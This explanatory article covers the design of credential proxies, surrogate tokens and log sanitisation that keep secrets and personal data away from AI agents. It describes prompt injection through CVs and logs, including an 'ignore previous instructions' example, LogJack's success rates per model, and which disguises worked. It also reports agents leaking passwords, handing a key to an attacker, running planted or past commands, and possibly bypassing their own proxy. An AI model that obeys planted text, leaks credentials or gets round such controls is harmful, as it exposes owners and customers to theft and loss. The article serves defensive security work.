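# Keeping credentials and personal data away from AI agents: surrogate tokens, sanitised logs and revocation

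## Why giving an agent a key and raw logs is risky

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, running code and reading the results. Companies now use agents to debug, operate and query live computer systems. An engineer who does this work normally has secret keys to the services involved and sees records about real customers. One architecture withholds both from the agent. The agent holds a surrogate token instead of a real key, and only a credential proxy can exchange the token for the key. The proxy is a program that runs outside the agent's environment. Log sanitisation removes or replaces secrets and personal data before the agent reads the logs. Discussions of this architecture often merge three questions: whether the agent can read a secret, what it can do with a secret it cannot read, and what its owner can undo afterwards.

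Agents already do this work on a large scale. When Microsoft put its Azure SRE Agent on general sale in 2026 (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running), it said that more than 1,300 of these agents were running across its own services and had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. The agent uses source code, logs and measurements, and can carry out repairs if the customer allows it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a demonstration in which its own agent traced a burst of errors to an overloaded database and a recent code change in four minutes, without human help. Both accounts come from the vendors themselves. AWS also mentions a more improvised practice, in which an engineer on night duty gives a general coding tool access to the logs and asks it to investigate. The engineer then has to decide on the spot what the agent may see.

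### Credentials, production data and the trust boundary

A program proves its right to use an outside service by sending a credential, such as a key, a password or an access token. The credential that the service actually accepts is the real credential, as opposed to a surrogate. Many real credentials are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard on their use, define by a single property: whoever possesses one can use it just as any other possessor could, with no further proof of identity. A banknote works in the same way. ("Token" here always means a credential or its stand-in, never the unit of text that a language model processes.)

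A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits, and it can be very wide. According to *Restricted API keys*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can do anything in that account, including creating charges and issuing refunds. Stripe also offers restricted keys with specific permissions that the account's owner assigns, so that a leaked key does less damage.

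Production data means the live records of a running service: its databases, its logs and the personal data in them. A log is a record to which a program adds a line whenever something happens. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* explains how secrets get into logs unintentionally: developers configure software to record whole requests, responses or data objects to help with debugging, and these contain personal details and authentication tokens. A logging statement can be harmless when a developer writes it and start leaking sensitive data a year later, after a colleague adds a field to the object. AWS's *Logging best practices* lists what to keep out of logs, which gives a fair idea of what careless logs contain: access tokens, session identifiers, passwords, database connection strings, health information and payment card data.

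A designer can draw a trust boundary between the agent and these things. This is a line between components with different levels of trust, where a program checks or changes whatever crosses. In its guide to deploying its agents securely, the AI company Anthropic suggests placing credentials outside the boundary that contains the agent, so that they stay protected if something goes wrong inside.

The main risk inside the agent is prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may comply.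 SQL injection, an older attack, also passes off data as commands, but to a database. Programmers can prevent it completely because a database can process commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and so advises using ordinary, deterministic code to limit what the system can do rather than counting on keeping hostile text out.

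### A failed refund

Suppose that customers of an online shop complain that their refunds never arrive, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. To investigate as a person would, the agent needs a key to the payment service, so that it can look up the refunds in question, and a week of the shop's logs. One line of those logs reads:

```
2026-11-24T09:14:07Z ERROR refund-worker auth="Bearer pt_7Qm2vX9tLc4R" email=nora.byrne@example.com city=Galway device="Fairphone 5" error=account_closed
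```

The line records a failed call from the shop's refund program to the payment service. The agent needs the error code at the end. The string after "Bearer" is a working access token, which the refund program sent with its request and then wrote into the log. The email address identifies the customer. The city and device model don't name anyone, but together they match far fewer people than either does alone.

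To diagnose the failure, the agent needs the error code, probably the time, and some way to tell whether two failures concern the same customer. It does not need the access token in the log line.

### From a pasted key to a loss

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), where "tokens" means units of text, describes how a careless mistake leads to real damage in five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. Its authors work for Corvic, and in the same paper they test the company's product for keeping keys away from agents. The five stages do not depend on that product, and evidence from other people supports each one.

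Introduction happens when a reusable secret arrives somewhere the agent can read it. The shop's engineer pastes the payment key into the chat, or saves it in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a group of agents at work in healthcare, reports twelve API keys (keys to the programming interfaces of outside services) in a single agent's shell configuration file. They included credentials for the code-hosting site GitHub and for Amazon's AI model service, and any process on the machine could read all of them. This was probably not unusually careless, since a survey of the field, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), concludes that the software around agents still has no standard practice for protecting secrets. At the shop, the log line also contains a token, and the engineer may never notice this second introduction.

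A key or personal detail that an agent reads can be copied to many places. It first enters the model's context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. Kenney and colleagues list where it can go from there, including conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. For example, the refund agent might write a short script with the payment key in it. If the script fails, the error report might include the line containing the key, and the agent might save both the script and the report to its notes. These stores are designed to keep text and make it easy to find again, so they are bad places for a secret. The Home Office points out that logs also pass from the running system to other stores with different readers and retention periods. Deleting the original chat message therefore leaves the other copies in place.

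Nothing is lost until the third stage, the trigger, which is whatever leads the agent to disclose or misuse the secret. This can happen without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the environment variables on the computer (named settings, where developers often keep keys) and leaked live passwords. This is one anecdote, from an article tagged with the name of a security vendor's product, but the mistake is plausible.

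Attackers can reach the agent through the logs. Shah (2026) observes in *LogJack* that programs usually record an error together with the input that caused it, so any user who can cause an error can write into the log. A customer of the shop could type instructions into the "reason for refund" box, formatted so that the refund program fails, and the agent would later read them as evidence. Shah planted 32 such texts in realistic cloud logs and tested each one five times on each of eight models, with tools that recorded the models' commands without running them. When the prompt invited the models to investigate and fix problems, a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word in between 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When the prompt forbade fixes, the rate was below 2% for seven of the models and 30% for Llama.

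The way an attack was disguised made a great difference. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted a text headed "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" and always fell for one that cited an invented operating procedure. Stronger models have appeared since Shah ran the test in April 2026, so the exact rates will not hold for current ones, and Shah treats the results as an upper bound for agents with fewer tools. The finding from the control trials may last longer. On logs that contained no attack, Llama still issued dangerous commands 44% of the time because it treated descriptions of past repairs as orders. An agent that can only read and report is also at risk. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested a small model on security logs with planted text and found its summaries substantially easier to corrupt than its classifications or proposed repairs, so the shop's engineer could receive a false account of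 why the refunds failed.

At the execution stage, the outcome depends on the key's scope. If the engineer handed over the account's full secret key because it was the one at hand, an agent that was supposed to look up refunds can also issue them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a similar hypothetical case. An attacker takes over a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, uses the agent's standing permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, the audit logs look legitimate throughout because a trusted agent performed every action.

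The last stage is persistence. Because a bearer token works for whoever holds it, a thief can use a stolen one from any computer, long after the agent has finished its task. Some tokens expire soon (the sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts an hour), but a long-lived key works until somebody revokes it, ending the authority it carries.

All five stages occurred at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to METR's account for public AI models. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written dashboard silently switched off the login check, leaving the dashboard open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the site and got the key by asking an agent for it, without needing any hidden text. Over the next three weeks the attacker used up about $600,000 worth of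 credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from their own experiments, and the key had no spending limit, so they didn't notice the theft until the rise in usage was too large to come from an evaluation.

### What changes if the agent never holds the key

Kenney and colleagues call the first two stages "eliminable by construction". If no reusable credential enters the text that the model sees or the environment in which its code runs, most of the places that would have kept a copy never receive one. The trigger remains, because planted text can influence the agent's choice of action without a key. Execution also remains, because an agent with nothing to steal can still send a destructive request that the proxy will authenticate. Persistence is reduced, because nobody can take the key from the agent, but a long-lived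 key still exists somewhere and works for anyone who gets it another way.

The same authors scored several threats before and after moving the key out of reach, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. A secret pasted into a prompt drops from 25 to 4, and the replay of a long-lived token from 20 to 8. Indirect prompt injection, which arrives in material the agent reads, drops from 25 to 12. A connection with too many permissions falls least, from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements by people assessing their own employer's product, not measurements. The last score is the most believable because it counts against the product.

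In METR's case, the attacker could not have stolen the key if it had been behind a proxy. But the attacker had also installed a login key on the researcher's machine, and could have kept sending requests from there through the proxy until METR shut the machine down.

### Authority goes out, data comes in

The first two stages disappear only if no credential reaches the agent by any path, and the shop's log line breaks that condition. Even if the engineer puts the payment key behind a proxy, a week of logs would still give the agent a working token in every failed request.

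The agent sends requests across the trust boundary, each carrying a right to do something at the payment service, and receives data through log lines, database rows and the service's replies. Credential substitution protects the requests by having the agent send a surrogate token, with the real credential added on the far side of the boundary. However, the agent can still read Nora Byrne's email address and the refund program's token in the logs. Sanitisation removes both from the log line before the agent sees it, but it doesn't remove a key that the engineer has pasted into the chat or limit what a request may do. A shop that adopts only one of these measures still has an agent that holds a secret. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that gathering user information, company data and API keys in one place makes an agentic system an attractive target.

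An agent can also leak data it has received by putting it in the body of a request. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a malicious file containing instructions for an agent to send customer data to an outside server. A network rule can block that request, but the agent can still send data to any permitted destination. Sanitising the logs helps here, unlike substituting a surrogate token for the key, because the agent cannot send an email address it never received.

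A log line with no secrets or personal data can still contain a planted command for the agent to run. Shah also tested filters built to detect such instructions. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, but both detected these texts once Shah removed the log formatting around them.

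## How a proxy exchanges a surrogate token for the real credential

The payment service accepts only requests that carry a valid key, but the refund agent has to query it without holding one. The credential proxy replaces the surrogate token in the agent's request with the real key before forwarding it. The payment service therefore receives an ordinary request, and its operator does not have to change anything.

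### One refund request, step by step

fnox's *Credential proxy* documents the exchange in detail. fnox is an open-source tool that fetches secrets from wherever a developer keeps them, such as a password manager, and it can run a credential proxy on the developer's own computer. The shop's engineer would start by writing a rule in fnox's settings file:

```
secret  = "PAYMENT_KEY"
domain  = "api.payments.example"
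header  = "authorization"
methods = ["GET"]
paths   = ["/v1/refunds/**"]
```

A header is a labelled line at the top of a web request, and the authorization header normally carries the credential. GET is the method for reading a record, whereas a request to create one usually uses POST. The rule therefore combines host binding with further conditions, letting the proxy use the payment key only at one host (a named server), in one header, and to look up refunds.

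When the engineer starts the agent through fnox, the tool reads the real key into its own memory and gives the agent environment variables. PAYMENT_KEY contains the surrogate, which fnox regenerates for each session, and HTTPS_PROXY contains the proxy's address. Most programs that send web requests check for HTTPS_PROXY and, if it is set, send their traffic to that address instead of straight to the destination. The address includes a password for the session, so that other people on a shared machine can't use the proxy to send requests with the shop's key.

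HTTPS encrypts a request between the program that sends it and the server that receives it, so the proxy must decrypt the request before it can find and replace the surrogate. fnox does this by splitting the connection in two. A program normally checks a server's identity by its certificate, a digital document that ties a domain name to an encryption key, and accepts the certificate if a certificate authority on its trusted list has signed it. At startup, fnox creates a temporary certificate authority and points the agent's programs to a file that makes them trust it. When the agent's script contacts api.payments.example, the proxy answers with its own certificate for that name, signed by this authority. The script accepts the certificate and sends the request, which the proxy can now decrypt. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real payment service and checks that service's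 certificate.

This would be a man-in-the-middle attack if an outsider did it, and Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an article about a similar proxy, uses the phrase "Man-in-the-middle by design". Anyone who had the temporary authority's private key could impersonate any website to the agent's programs, so fnox never writes that key to disk. It also deletes the certificate file when the agent exits.

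The proxy can now read what the agent sent:

```
GET /v1/refunds/rf_5083 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer surrogate_b7e1c94f20
```

The host, method, path and header all match the rule, so the proxy makes the substitution and forwards this:

```
GET /v1/refunds/rf_5083 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer live_Hs6Jd0xWn3Qe
```

Suppose planted text in the logs persuades the agent to issue a refund instead. That request would use POST, so it would not match the rule, and fnox would refuse it. By default, fnox also refuses requests to any host without a rule. Other products let some of these requests through with the surrogate unchanged, so the recipient gets a string it cannot use. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, this happens in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, when a request goes to a host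 outside the credential's list.

The payment service's reply travels back through the same proxy. It normally contains only the refund's status, but some services repeat the request's headers in error messages, which would include the real key. fnox searches each response for the key and replaces it with the surrogate. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, has a similar filter for one class of secrets in its product for agents. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the filter can recognise a secret in its original form and in three common encodings. These secrets must be at least eight characters long, probably because a shorter string could appear in a response by chance.

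Filtering can change a response so much that the agent's software can't read it. Docker's proxy returns an error instead of forwarding a partial response or one in an encoding it doesn't support. The filter also misses a secret that a service has split across two fields, which is one of several ways a real credential can still reach an agent.

The exchange works only if the agent's software sends its traffic through the proxy. fnox's developers tested common clients on Linux, including curl, Python and Node, and the substitution worked. When they ran Node without the proxy settings, it connected directly to the service and sent the surrogate instead of the key. A client that bypasses the proxy therefore fails to log in but does not expose the key.

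### Four places to keep the key

Products differ in what they give the agent and where they keep the real credential.

| Design | What the agent's environment holds | Where the real credential is | How the proxy obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random surrogate | A meaningless string | A vault, or the proxy's memory | Looks up the string |
| Sealed surrogate | The real credential in encrypted form | Inside the surrogate | Decrypts the surrogate with a private key |
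| Injection without a surrogate | Nothing, or the name of a connection | A vault, or the proxy's memory | Goes by the destination or the connection's name |
| Authentication built into a resource | A resource that already works, such as a code repository | The resource's configuration, or a proxy in front of it | Needs no lookup, because someone set it up beforehand |

A random surrogate has no mathematical relation to the key, so no agent, however capable, can work out the key from the surrogate. The proxy, or a vault (an encrypted store for secrets) behind it, records which surrogate stands for which key. A drawback is that the vault holds every key in one place.

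Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, published a different design in 2023, in which the surrogate itself contains the credential. Its article *Tokenized Tokens* explains the reason, which was unrelated to AI agents: the company's web application, written with the Rails framework, had been accumulating secrets, and its engineers trusted Rails less than any other part of their system. A conventional secrets manager would have provided an audit trail and made keys easier to change, but most of the secrets were bearer tokens, which the application had to read into memory to use, and an attacker who took over the application could read them there. Writing a small service for each outside company would have meant a lot of repeated work, so the engineers wrote a single proxy, called Tokenizer, that could handle nearly all of those companies.

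Tokenizer uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public half of a key pair but only the holder of the private half can decrypt it. (The pair is of a common type called Curve25519.) Fly.io encrypts, or "seals", each new credential with Tokenizer's public key, and the web application stores the result. As the tool's documentation, *Tokenizer* (2023), shows, the sealed package can also contain conditions on its use:

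```
sealed = Encrypt(Tokenizer's public key,
                 real credential + hash of a client password + allowed hosts)
```

To call an outside service, the application sends its request through Tokenizer with the sealed package in one extra header and the client password in another. Tokenizer decrypts the package, checks the password against its hash (a one-way fingerprint), checks the destination against the list of hosts, and writes the real credential into the request. A thief who copies the sealed package can't use it without the password.

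The host list is for the worse case, in which an attacker controls the whole application and therefore has both. Without the list, the attacker could send a request through Tokenizer to a server that repeats whatever it receives, and read the credential in the reply.

Tokenizer stores no credentials, so its operators have only one secret to protect, the private key. Anyone who gets that key can open every sealed credential they can find. Tokenizer also needs no local certificate authority, because the application sends unencrypted HTTP to the proxy, which switches to HTTPS for the outside service. This is safe only if the link between the application and the proxy is secure, and Fly.io assumes a private network.

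When a customer logs in with a Google account, Google issues a new token through a standard exchange called OAuth. An application that did this exchange itself would briefly handle the token before sealing it. Fly.io's second program, SSOkenizer, does the exchange instead and gives the application a token that is already sealed. Claude Managed Agents can also expose new tokens, because its proxy substitutes secrets only in outgoing requests. If the agent's software uses a stored secret to obtain a session token, the new token arrives in the agent's environment in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to do the exchange elsewhere and store the resulting token in the vault.

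Some designs use no surrogate token. For healthcare agents, *Caging the Agents* describes a "sidecar", a small program that runs beside each agent and holds all the agent's keys. The agent sends a request without a credential to the sidecar's local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a proxy that adds authentication headers in a similar way. In the product that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent's code receives only a list of connector identifiers, each the name of a configured connection to an outside service. The proxy adds each connection's credential to requests for that connection's host.

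Kenney and colleagues ran code in this product's sandbox that prepared a request to GitHub without a credential, and GitHub still answered as if to a logged-in user. A request to FRED, a database of economic statistics, kept the key secret but failed, because the product put the key in the authorization header and FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address. A surrogate reduces this problem, because the agent's software already places it where the service expects the key. A surrogate also lets an agent choose between two credentials for the same host, such as a read-only key and one that can make changes, which isn't possible if the proxy selects credentials only by destination.

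Building authentication into a resource hides the mechanism from the agent most completely. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. While preparing the agent's environment, the service uses an access token to copy the repository and adds the token to the "remote", git's record of where the original is stored. The agent can then run git's push and pull commands without handling the token.

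How safe this is depends on details that Anthropic's description doesn't specify. In an ordinary git setup, a token written into the remote's address sits in a configuration file that any program in the same environment can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a clearer arrangement, used in the web version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The git program in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the action the agent is attempting, for example by confirming that it is pushing only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

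### Software that checks the key's format

Many programs check a key's format before using it. GitHub's tokens often begin with "ghp_", for example, and a client library may refuse to start if its key lacks that prefix. A random surrogate fails this check before the proxy can replace it with the real key. fnox therefore lets the user specify a surrogate for each rule, such as "ghp_" followed by zeros. Varlock, another tool for managing secrets, gives a similar example for Anthropic's keys. Docker's standard surrogate is the fixed phrase "proxy-managed", and users can set up a custom secret for software that rejects it.

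A person who finds a realistic surrogate in a log may think that a real key has leaked or, worse, may mistake a real key for a surrogate and leave it there. Payment companies had the same problem with substitutes for card numbers. The *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011), from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, recommend a mechanism for distinguishing substitutes from real card numbers, because otherwise a company may not notice that its substitution has stopped working. For surrogate keys, a long run of zeros after the prefix is a simple way to do this, provided that the software accepts it.

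### Requests that need a signature

Substitution works only if the agent's software sends the secret itself. Some services never receive it. AWS gives each customer a secret key, and the customer's software uses it to compute a signature for every request. AWS holds a copy of the key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the shop keeps its logs at AWS, the agent has to sign its requests to read them. The method, Signature Version 4 or SigV4, relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key:

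```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, summary of the request)
```

In AWS's SigV4 scheme, the client uses a secret key to sign a summary of the request's method, path, main headers and usually its body. An agent that signs with a surrogate instead of the real key produces a wrong signature. The proxy can't fix the request by substitution, because the request contains the signature but no copy of the surrogate key. Anthropic lists SigV4 among the cases that its environment-variable surrogates do not support.

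The solution is for the proxy to sign the request. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* lets the agent's software sign with surrogate keys as if they were real. The proxy reads the region and service from the request, discards the false signature and computes a new one with the real key. The owner can also restrict signing to particular regions and services. The proxy blocks two kinds of request it doesn't support, which are web addresses with the signature built in, used by customers to share files, and certain uploads that the software signs in pieces as it sends them. Amazon's own *AWS SigV4 Proxy* is simpler because it signs and forwards whatever requests arrive, without requiring a false signature. Tokenizer can also compute an HMAC signature with a sealed key, by default over the request body.

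Developers have long done something similar with SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. An SSH agent (which has nothing to do with AI) is a program that holds a person's private keys and signs login challenges on request. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the company's product forwards this service into the AI agent's environment by default. The private keys stay on the developer's machine, but any process in the environment can request a signature.

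### The debt to payment cards

The idea of a surrogate comes from the payments industry, and Fly.io chose the name Tokenizer to acknowledge this. Card tokenisation replaces a payment card number with a token, and a vault records which token stands for which number. A shop can store the tokens and use them for later business, including refunds, without keeping any card numbers. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's guidelines, a provider can assign tokens at random or produce them by encrypting the card number, which matches the choice between random and sealed surrogates. An encrypted token is still an encrypted card number, so further security rules may apply to it. The guidelines also warn that a vault is often the most attractive target for an attacker, and both points apply to credentials too.

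A card tokenisation system can let an authorised program exchange a token for the card number, but a credential proxy should have no operation that returns the real key. The proxy uses the key on the agent's behalf, so the agent needs the proxy for every request.

A stolen surrogate can also be more useful to a thief than an ordinary card token. The guidelines aim for tokens that have "no value to an attacker", so that a thief who copies a shop's database gains nothing. They make an exception for "high-value tokens", which someone can use to start a payment. These may be as useful to a thief as the card numbers themselves, so the guidelines call for extra controls to detect and prevent fraud. The agent's surrogate is always of this kind, because its purpose is to make something happen at an outside service. It is worthless on a computer that can't reach the proxy, but it still needs protection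 because anyone who can send requests from the agent's environment can use it just as the agent does.

### Docker, Deno and Azure

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent on the developer's computer in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The real keys stay outside the microVM in the computer's password store, or in a file if a Linux machine has no such store. According to Docker's *Architecture*, when a request leaves the microVM, the proxy checks whether the network rules permit the destination, and only then fetches the key and rewrites the header.

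For ordinary services, the proxy chooses the key by destination and overwrites the header. The phrase "proxy-managed" is there only for software that won't start without a key, so the system is closer to injection without a surrogate. Docker's custom secrets, by contrast, use substitution. Each secret has its own random surrogate, which the proxy replaces only in chosen headers and in requests to chosen hosts.

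Docker can bind a credential to a broad set of hosts. By default, it sends a stored GitHub credential to six, including the one for Gist, GitHub's code-sharing service. When a third-party add-on asks for a credential, the user must supply the key and separately approve the domains that will receive it. Docker adds stored credentials only to HTTPS requests, which keeps the key from crossing the internet unencrypted.

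In February 2026, Deno, which makes a JavaScript runtime, introduced a hosted sandbox for running code written by language models without human review. When creating the sandbox, the developer gives each secret a value and a list of approved hosts. In Deno's example, a program that prints the variable holding a secret gets DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER followed by a long random string. The real key appears only in requests to the approved hosts.

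According to Deno's documentation, a Deno sandbox can contact any host on the internet by default. To limit which hosts it can contact, the developer has to set a list separate from the one for secrets. If the developer sets only the list for secrets, an agent misled by planted text could not send the payment key to an attacker's server, but it could send Nora Byrne's email address.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent keeps no long-lived key in the agent's environment. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token for each tool call, scoped to that call. A network proxy adds the token to the request, and the service discards it when the call ends. The *Security Overview* says tool code never handles credentials directly. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes this slightly differently, saying that the identity service issues the token "to the tool process",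 which then makes the authenticated call.

Where the token is added matters because tool processes also run Python code and shell commands that the agent writes. That code might be able to read a token that enters the process, although the token would expire soon. Having the proxy add the token outside the process prevents this.

### Claude Managed Agents and the limits of narrow scope

Anthropic designed the first version of Claude Managed Agents to run in one container (an isolated environment for running software). The container held the conversation record, the code that Claude wrote, the credentials, and the harness (the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls). A prompt injection could therefore expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic later moved the harness and the record out of the container and made the credentials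 inaccessible to the code that Claude runs.

A customer of the service now creates a vault for each end user and names the vaults to use when starting a session. The vault serves two kinds of connection. The first is to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. Claude's request to one of these tools goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a session token. The proxy uses the token to find the credential in the vault and calls the service itself, so even the harness never receives the credential. The session token is a surrogate for every credential in the session's vaults, and the proxy chooses among them by the address of the tool's server.

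The second kind is for command-line programs and direct web requests. Anthropic added it so that agents could use existing programs, and its *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Notion's and Sentry's command-line tools among those that work. The environment variable holds a random surrogate, which the proxy replaces with the real credential as the request leaves. By default, the proxy can make the replacement in both the request headers and the body, but the customer can limit it to either one. Anthropic recommends headers alone if the service permits it, because an agent often assembles the body from the material it is working on. For example, the refund agent might copy its settings, including the surrogate, into a support ticket. If replacement in the body was on and the ticket went to an approved host, the proxy would put the real payment key in the ticket, where others could read it.

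According to Anthropic's technical reference *Credentials*, the host list can have up to 16 entries. Each is a host name, an IP address or a pattern that covers a domain's subdomains, and none can specify a path. At the shop, the list could therefore restrict the payment key to the payment service, but unlike fnox's rule, it could not distinguish looking up refunds from issuing them. The engineer would have to ask the payment service for a key with a narrower scope to get that protection.

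Anthropic considered replacing this arrangement with a narrowly scoped token that the agent would hold itself, and rejected the idea. It objects that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that Claude keeps getting more capable. To decide that a restricted token is harmless, a designer has to imagine everything its holder could do with it, which changes with each new model. In Anthropic's example, an attacker who gets the tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them.

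The same article describes a harmless case of an assumption going out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the model's context periodically. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, so the workaround was no longer useful. A mistaken assumption about a token would do more harm, because people might not notice it until an agent had misused the token.

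The argument is a good reason to keep even a weak token away from the agent, but narrow scope is still necessary. What the agent can do through the proxy depends on the credential's scope and the proxy's rules. The engineer who sets these has to make the same kind of guess about the model's abilities, because a more capable model may find harmful combinations of permitted requests that the engineer did not foresee. Anthropic's git proxy keeps the real token out of the sandbox and also limits pushes to one branch.

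## How a real credential can still reach the agent

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested whether a working credential proxy keeps keys away from an agent's code. The proxy was Corvic Security Vault, which their employer sells, and they used the company's own account.

### The Corvic experiments

The two experiments each ran a program in the product's sandbox, which limits what a program can read and contact. The program received the name of one configured connection, to the economic database FRED in the first experiment and to GitHub in the second. It then worked through a fixed list of probes, each with a passing result defined beforehand.

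A sandbox with no network access would keep every key secret but would be useless, so the tests included a positive control, a request that had to succeed. This was the request to GitHub without a credential, and it succeeded. The negative controls were requests that had to arrive without the key. Some went to echo services, public websites that send back whatever they receive, so their replies showed what had left the sandbox. Others went to unrelated services that require a login.

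All 16 probes passed. The program found 20 environment variables, but none had a name that suggested a secret or a value in a common key format. None of the 12 credential files it checked for existed. The GitHub request had no authorization header when the program prepared it, so the product must have added one where the program couldn't read it. Three echo services returned no trace of a key, and OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of a login even while the GitHub connection was active. Requests also went to two internal addresses from which programs on Amazon's and Google's rented machines can obtain the machine's own credentials, but neither address responded within six seconds.

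The probes covered seven domains. Five tested whether the product attached the key only for the right host, and one tested whether an authorised connection worked. The other five domains, with two probes each, were environment variables, files, disclosure to other sites, the key's visibility to the calling program, and cloud credentials.

The authors scored function separately from security, so the 16 results do not include the FRED connection's failure to log in, which the misplaced key caused. That failure still weakens the first experiment, because nothing in it shows that the product attached FRED's key to any request. The echo services would have returned the same clean results if the product had never sent the key. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because its positive control worked, but it used only two echo services and one unrelated service.

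The authors describe the study as small and make no claim about how often such a product fails. Their search recognised keys mainly by their opening characters, so it could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format. They also list attacks that they did not test:

- **Redirects.** A web server can send a client on to another address. A proxy that followed the redirect with the key still attached would deliver it to a host that nobody had approved.
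- **DNS rebinding.** An attacker who controls a domain name changes the address behind it between a program's check and its connection.
- **Token refresh.** An agent might capture a new token when the product renews an OAuth login.
- **A hostile approved service.** All the echo services in the experiments were unapproved, so the results don't cover an approved service that sends the key back.

The study also did not cover MCP sessions, browser tools, or how the product encrypts and stores its keys. Its main suggestion for further work is to run an established set of prompt injection attacks against an agent that uses the product, which would be a harder test than a fixed list of probes.

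### Keys left in files

A proxy protects only the keys that people have moved into it. On 11 March 2026, the healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* audited the nine machines that ran its agents and made four serious findings. One agent's shell configuration file contained twelve keys. On the same machine, every user account could read a settings file containing all of the agent's stored credentials. A second machine had the same fault, and a third had an AWS key in its shell configuration. The other six machines had only minor findings or none.

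The company dealt with all four findings that day by deleting the keys from the shell files and restricting the settings files to their owner. However, it saved backups of the shell files, which presumably still contain the keys, and an agent that runs under the owner's account can still read the restricted settings files. Four lesser findings, all concerning settings files in the agents' working folders, remained open. The audit came more than three weeks after the company had introduced a hardened machine image with tighter permissions on such files, so the new image had not removed the older copies.

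The company's longer-term remedy is the sidecar proxy, which runs in a separate container and also limits the rate, size and destinations of the agent's requests. *Caging the Agents* says the sidecar eliminates this whole class of finding, and its summary describes the architecture as deployed. However, its detailed timeline lists the sidecar as part of a system the company was still migrating to, and the paper reports no audit from after the move. The claim is therefore based on the design alone, and it is plausible provided that nobody copies the old settings files into the new containers.

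These agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework with a feature for keeping keys out of settings files. The user replaces a key with a reference to where it is stored, and the software loads the real value into memory when it starts. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* warns that this is "not a process-isolation boundary". The agent can still use its ordinary file tools to open any readable copy of the key that remains. Likely places include backups, copied configurations and lists of models that OpenClaw generated earlier.

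The user has to replace each supported key with a reference, delete the old copies and run an audit command until it finds nothing. Some credentials can't use references, including the tokens that renew OAuth logins. OpenClaw recommends isolating these or putting them behind an external proxy. For SSH keys, the feature itself writes the real value to a temporary file, though with restricted permissions.

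An agent can also find keys in the code it works on. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, which counted about 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in changes published on GitHub in 2024. It found at least one secret in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned. Some of the secrets were probably expired keys or false matches, but an agent that copies a repository may well receive a working key. Kenney and colleagues recommend software that detects and blocks keys in prompts, notebooks and chat messages, and offers the user an easy way to set up a proper connection instead.

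### An agent on the same account as the proxy

On a developer's computer, the agent and the proxy often run under the same user account, and the operating system normally lets programs on the same account read each other's files. fnox stops other programs from reading its memory, but its documentation warns that a program running as the same user can still read its settings, or run fnox itself to get the key. Varlock has the same weakness. Its developers say that a determined agent could start a process outside the proxy's view and fetch the secrets from their source. Varlock also does not reload its rules at the agent's request, so that the agent can't approve its own changes, but this check relies on markers that the agent could remove.

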